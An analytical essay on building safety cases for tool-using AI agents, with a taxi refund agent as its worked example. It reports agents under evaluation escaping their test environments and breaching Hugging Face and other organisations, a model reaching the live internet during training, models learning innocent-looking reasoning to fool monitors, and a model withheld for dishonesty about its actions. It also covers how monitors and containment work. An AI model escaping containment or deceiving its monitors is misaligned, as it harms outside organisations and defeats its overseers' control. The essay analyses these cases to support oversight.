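Without a specific application to assess, developers of the most advanced models have mostly assumed a very harmful one. Bloomfield and Rushby make this point about the commitments AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, which in their view focus on malicious users and catastrophic harm. Nobody explained how the companies chose those hazards. Studies that started from healthcare, law or education found quite different hazards, such as unfairness.

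Their remedy is an open assessment of hazards across many applications, followed by a full analysis of representative ones, including the hazard analysis and the validation of safety requirements. The refund agent would be a reasonable candidate. Analyzing it would show whether a proposed test provides any evidence about the risk of disclosing addresses. An analysis of biological weapons would not show this.

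They also found the methods in company and government safety frameworks weak. None of the frameworks they examined mentioned safety monitors or layers of protection. The frameworks relied on weak evidence such as red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its flaws, and their remedy for problems was to adjust the model itself. The academic proposal "Guaranteed Safe AI" was better, but it covered only three of the eight steps and left out hazard analysis.

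Some of this criticism is now out of date. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits the risks the company tracks to those that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, including monitoring of all internal deployments that use tools.

The complaint about worst cases still applies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI says its other safeguards cover many lesser harms, but the harm caused by a refund agent that gives an address to a violent man would not meet the definition. Someone other than OpenAI has to analyse that hazard, and the taxi company may not realise it is responsible for doing so.

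### York's whole-system argument

The safety engineers at York keep the same approach for narrow and general-purpose AI. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, call it balanced, integrated and grounded, and start from the whole system instead of the model. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation, the argument combines three of York's existing methods. The table applies them to the refund agent and to an agent that a developer sells for any purpose:

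| Part | What it contributes | Refund agent | Agent for any purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRAISE | Claims about whether using the system is ethically acceptable | The company can examine who is wrongly refused a refund | Nobody knows who will be affected |
| SACE | The operating context, the hazards, and behaviour outside the context | The company can describe the inbox, the records and the payment system | The developer has to invent a context |
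| AMLAS | Requirements, data, training and verification for the learned component | The company can set requirements and test against them, but did not choose the training data | Training came before anybody knew the requirements |

The parts connect from the top down. University of York's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy announces world-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* explains that the argument refines its ethical claims for the wider system, such as a fleet of mobile robots, and for the social setting, such as grocery deliveries in a city. For the refund agent, a fairness claim might become a testable requirement that passengers who write poor English get refunds as often as others with the same complaint.

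This works for an application, and it gives the taxi company a good reason to reject a supplier's assurance that "the model is safe". The developer of a general-purpose agent would still lack the context, and would have to combine this with Bloomfield and Rushby's representative applications, then argue that these resemble what customers do. AMLAS would also need changes, because under it engineers are supposed to derive the data from the safety requirements.

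### Reusable templates and a worked case

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, offer application builders more ready-made material. They reviewed 112 studies and sorted the claims, arguments and evidence that a case might use. The distinctions can be useful. "The agent is incapable of serious harm" and "the agent is capable of serious harm, but controls prevent it" are both claims about capability, but the first needs tests of the model and the second needs tests of the controls. The paper then combines these elements into four patterns:

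| Pattern | Problem | What the writer argues |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery-driven evaluation | Abilities and hazards come to light only in testing | The team has explained and fixed each hazard it found, and the remaining risk is below a limit |
| Marginal risk without ground truth | Nobody knows the right answers | The system is no worse than what it replaces |
| Continuous evolution | The model, data and tools keep changing | The system is still acceptably safe after the latest update |
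| Threshold comparator | Several numerical limits apply and may conflict | The system meets them, and the order of priority is justified |

The worked case uses the second pattern. Two people normally score each bid for a government contract, and a pilot system replaced one of them with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. The team gave the model the bid and the scoring rules but did not train it on past decisions. Such training would have made its agreement with people look better than it was. On 200 synthetic bids, the average inconsistency was 2.8% for the model and a person, and 3.0% for two people. Lee and colleagues conclude that the new process is no worse, within a tolerance of 5%.

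The paper's conclusion needs more careful treatment. The paper reports the difference as −0.2% in one place and 2.8% in another. If the 5% limit applies to the difference between the two processes, inconsistency could rise from 3% to 8% and still pass. If it applies to the inconsistency itself, the test includes no comparison with people. Agreement is also weak evidence of quality, because a person and a model that both favour well-written bids will agree even when a well-written bid comes from a bad supplier.

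The example does show that a team can write a bounded case around a general-purpose model once the model has a fixed job and something to compare it with. But this system only reads documents and writes assessments, while the refund agent also moves money and sends messages. For systems like the refund agent, the most instructive evidence comes from tests that went wrong.

### When the test reached the outside world

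In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were being evaluated on their hacking skills when they broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* says they did this while trying to complete a task.

Anthropic, another leading developer, disclosed the same month that its Claude models had breached three organisations. Anadolu Agency reported that the breaches occurred during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April.

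In both cases, the testers had in effect claimed that nothing the agent did in the test environment could affect anyone outside it, and the claim was false. A taxi company can make the same mistake about a closed street, but a taxi cannot search for a way out at the speed of a computer. A description of an agent's environment therefore has to go beyond a list of approved tools and cover everything the agent *could* reach, including what its designers never meant it to use.

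The Hugging Face attack also involved several agents. Taxis that share a map can fail at the same moment, but they cannot plan together. Testing one agent at a time reveals little about what hundreds will do once they can exchange messages. York's SACE does not cover groups of cooperating systems, so a company that followed it carefully could still miss this hazard. The case should state how many agents will run at once and which of them can communicate, and include tests that try to break the isolation between the others. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet, escape their security boundaries and contact agents from which they should be isolated.

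No malicious user took part in the attack, so a hazard analysis confined to misuse would have missed it. Bloomfield and Rushby had warned of this problem with the Seoul commitments.

These events also change what counts as a first deployment. Testing an autonomous taxi on a track exposes few outsiders to risk, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledges that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they become more capable. An authority that doesn't ask for an assurance case until product launch may therefore be asking too late.

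### Safety cases for training

OpenAI has begun to apply the idea to training. On 29 September 2026 it published guidelines, under the title "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training", for reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes three subjects that they cover:

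- **Alignment training**, which should teach the model to act as its developers intend. Developers should check the training tasks and avoid rewarding a model for cheating. They should also track whether it recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress.
- **Containment**, which should keep the model inside its test environment. Developers should attack their own systems with versions of the model still in training, and store records of its actions where nobody can alter them.
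- **Monitoring**, which should detect harmful actions as they happen, alert a person on call and automatically pause the run.

Each subject could become a branch of a safety case, with claims that an outsider could challenge. Developers can also pause work until they have enough evidence. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment.

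The three branches are less independent than they look. Much of the monitoring depends on the model's written reasoning. If automated graders reward reasoning that looks innocent, the model may learn to write innocent reasoning while behaving as before. Alignment tests and the monitor could then both give misleadingly good results because the written reasoning no longer reflects the model's behavior. Under OpenAI's guidelines, automated graders should therefore not have access to the reasoning.

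There is also no proven argument to put in the branches. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) rated sixteen possible arguments on how practical they were, how much confidence they could give and whether they would work for very powerful systems. Monitoring and readable reasoning were among the best, but no argument got full marks. OpenAI itself calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the proposal would be enough but thinks full implementation would be a huge improvement on current practice.

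The guidelines cover neither internal nor external deployment. Even a perfect case for a training run would show only that the run was unlikely to hurt anybody while it lasted. The taxi company would still have to show that its refund agent keeps addresses private.

### The four questions for an agent with tools

**What is the system, and where will it operate?** The taxi company can answer this for the refund agent. It can list the accounts and records the agent can reach, the people who write to it and the number of copies running, and then pay somebody to try to get past those limits. Nobody can answer it today for an agent that customers may connect to anything. The developer can describe representative uses and the permissions in each, but the July incidents show that a developer can be wrong even about an environment it built.

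The description should also state what happens when the agent stops. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that a general-purpose robot has no way of stopping that is always safe, since it may be balancing or carrying a load. Similarly, if the refund agent halts after paying a passenger but before recording the payment, its replacement may pay the passenger again.

For a fixed job, the company can decide how much trust the agent needs by comparing it with the staff who did the work before and deciding how many wrong refunds or disclosed addresses the company could defend. It should allow far fewer disclosed addresses than wrong refunds. For general-purpose agents, there is no accepted figure for how much trust is required.

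On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how capable models may become before developers show sufficient safeguards. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model. One proposed measure is perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity may help to decide when a developer needs stronger evidence, but it measures ability, not how much harm is tolerable or to whom.

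Interdependencies get even less attention, partly because the term "systemic risk" is confusing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses it for the catastrophic risks covered by a Californian law and for the risks that European law attaches to the most capable general-purpose models. A developer could assess all of those risks without considering what would happen if refund agents at a thousand companies, all running the same model, failed at the same time.

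A general-purpose agent can sometimes be trustworthy enough for initial deployment, if the safety of the application depends mainly on something simpler than the model. For an agent that issues refunds, the payment system can refuse any refund above €30 and any that would take the day's total above €3,000, whatever the agent requests. An engineer can test these limits thoroughly without understanding the model. Preventing the agent from revealing addresses is harder, because a monitor that recognises every way of revealing one would need much of the agent's skill with language. The company would do better to give the agent trip records without addresses.

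The evidence is much weaker where the agent needs broad access to be useful. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks, which employees used on a limited scale. The model failed in new ways that pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and restored limited use. Measuring only how often an agent finishes its task would hide many such failures, because a task completed by breaking a rule counts as a success.

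Tests can still give good reasons not to release an agent. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September after it did worse than its predecessor on honesty about its own actions and on asking permission before going beyond its task. Passing the same tests would be weaker evidence in favor of release, because an agent could still fail in ways that nobody has thought to test for.

Whether an agent will stay trustworthy is the hardest question to answer. Lee and colleagues note that a supplier may change the model and that the application's owner has no control over this. The taxi company can ask for a fixed version and notice of changes, and repeat its tests before switching versions. It would also need to know when the agent gets a new tool, since access to a calendar or a staff directory could create a hazard even if the model stays the same.

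Some evidence on monitoring is encouraging. OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through its new monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In September, when a model in training reached the live internet through a gap in its restrictions, the system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

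The two detections in two attempts are probably not a fair sample, because OpenAI built the system after the first incident, and an escape that no monitor noticed might not appear in any report. Even if they were a fair sample, they would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a system that misses three quarters of such events.

The speed of the response also matters. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30. An hour would have been soon enough in July, but a refund agent with a faulty update could email thousands of passengers in that time. The company running the agent would therefore need a limit on messages per minute that takes effect before anybody reads an alert.
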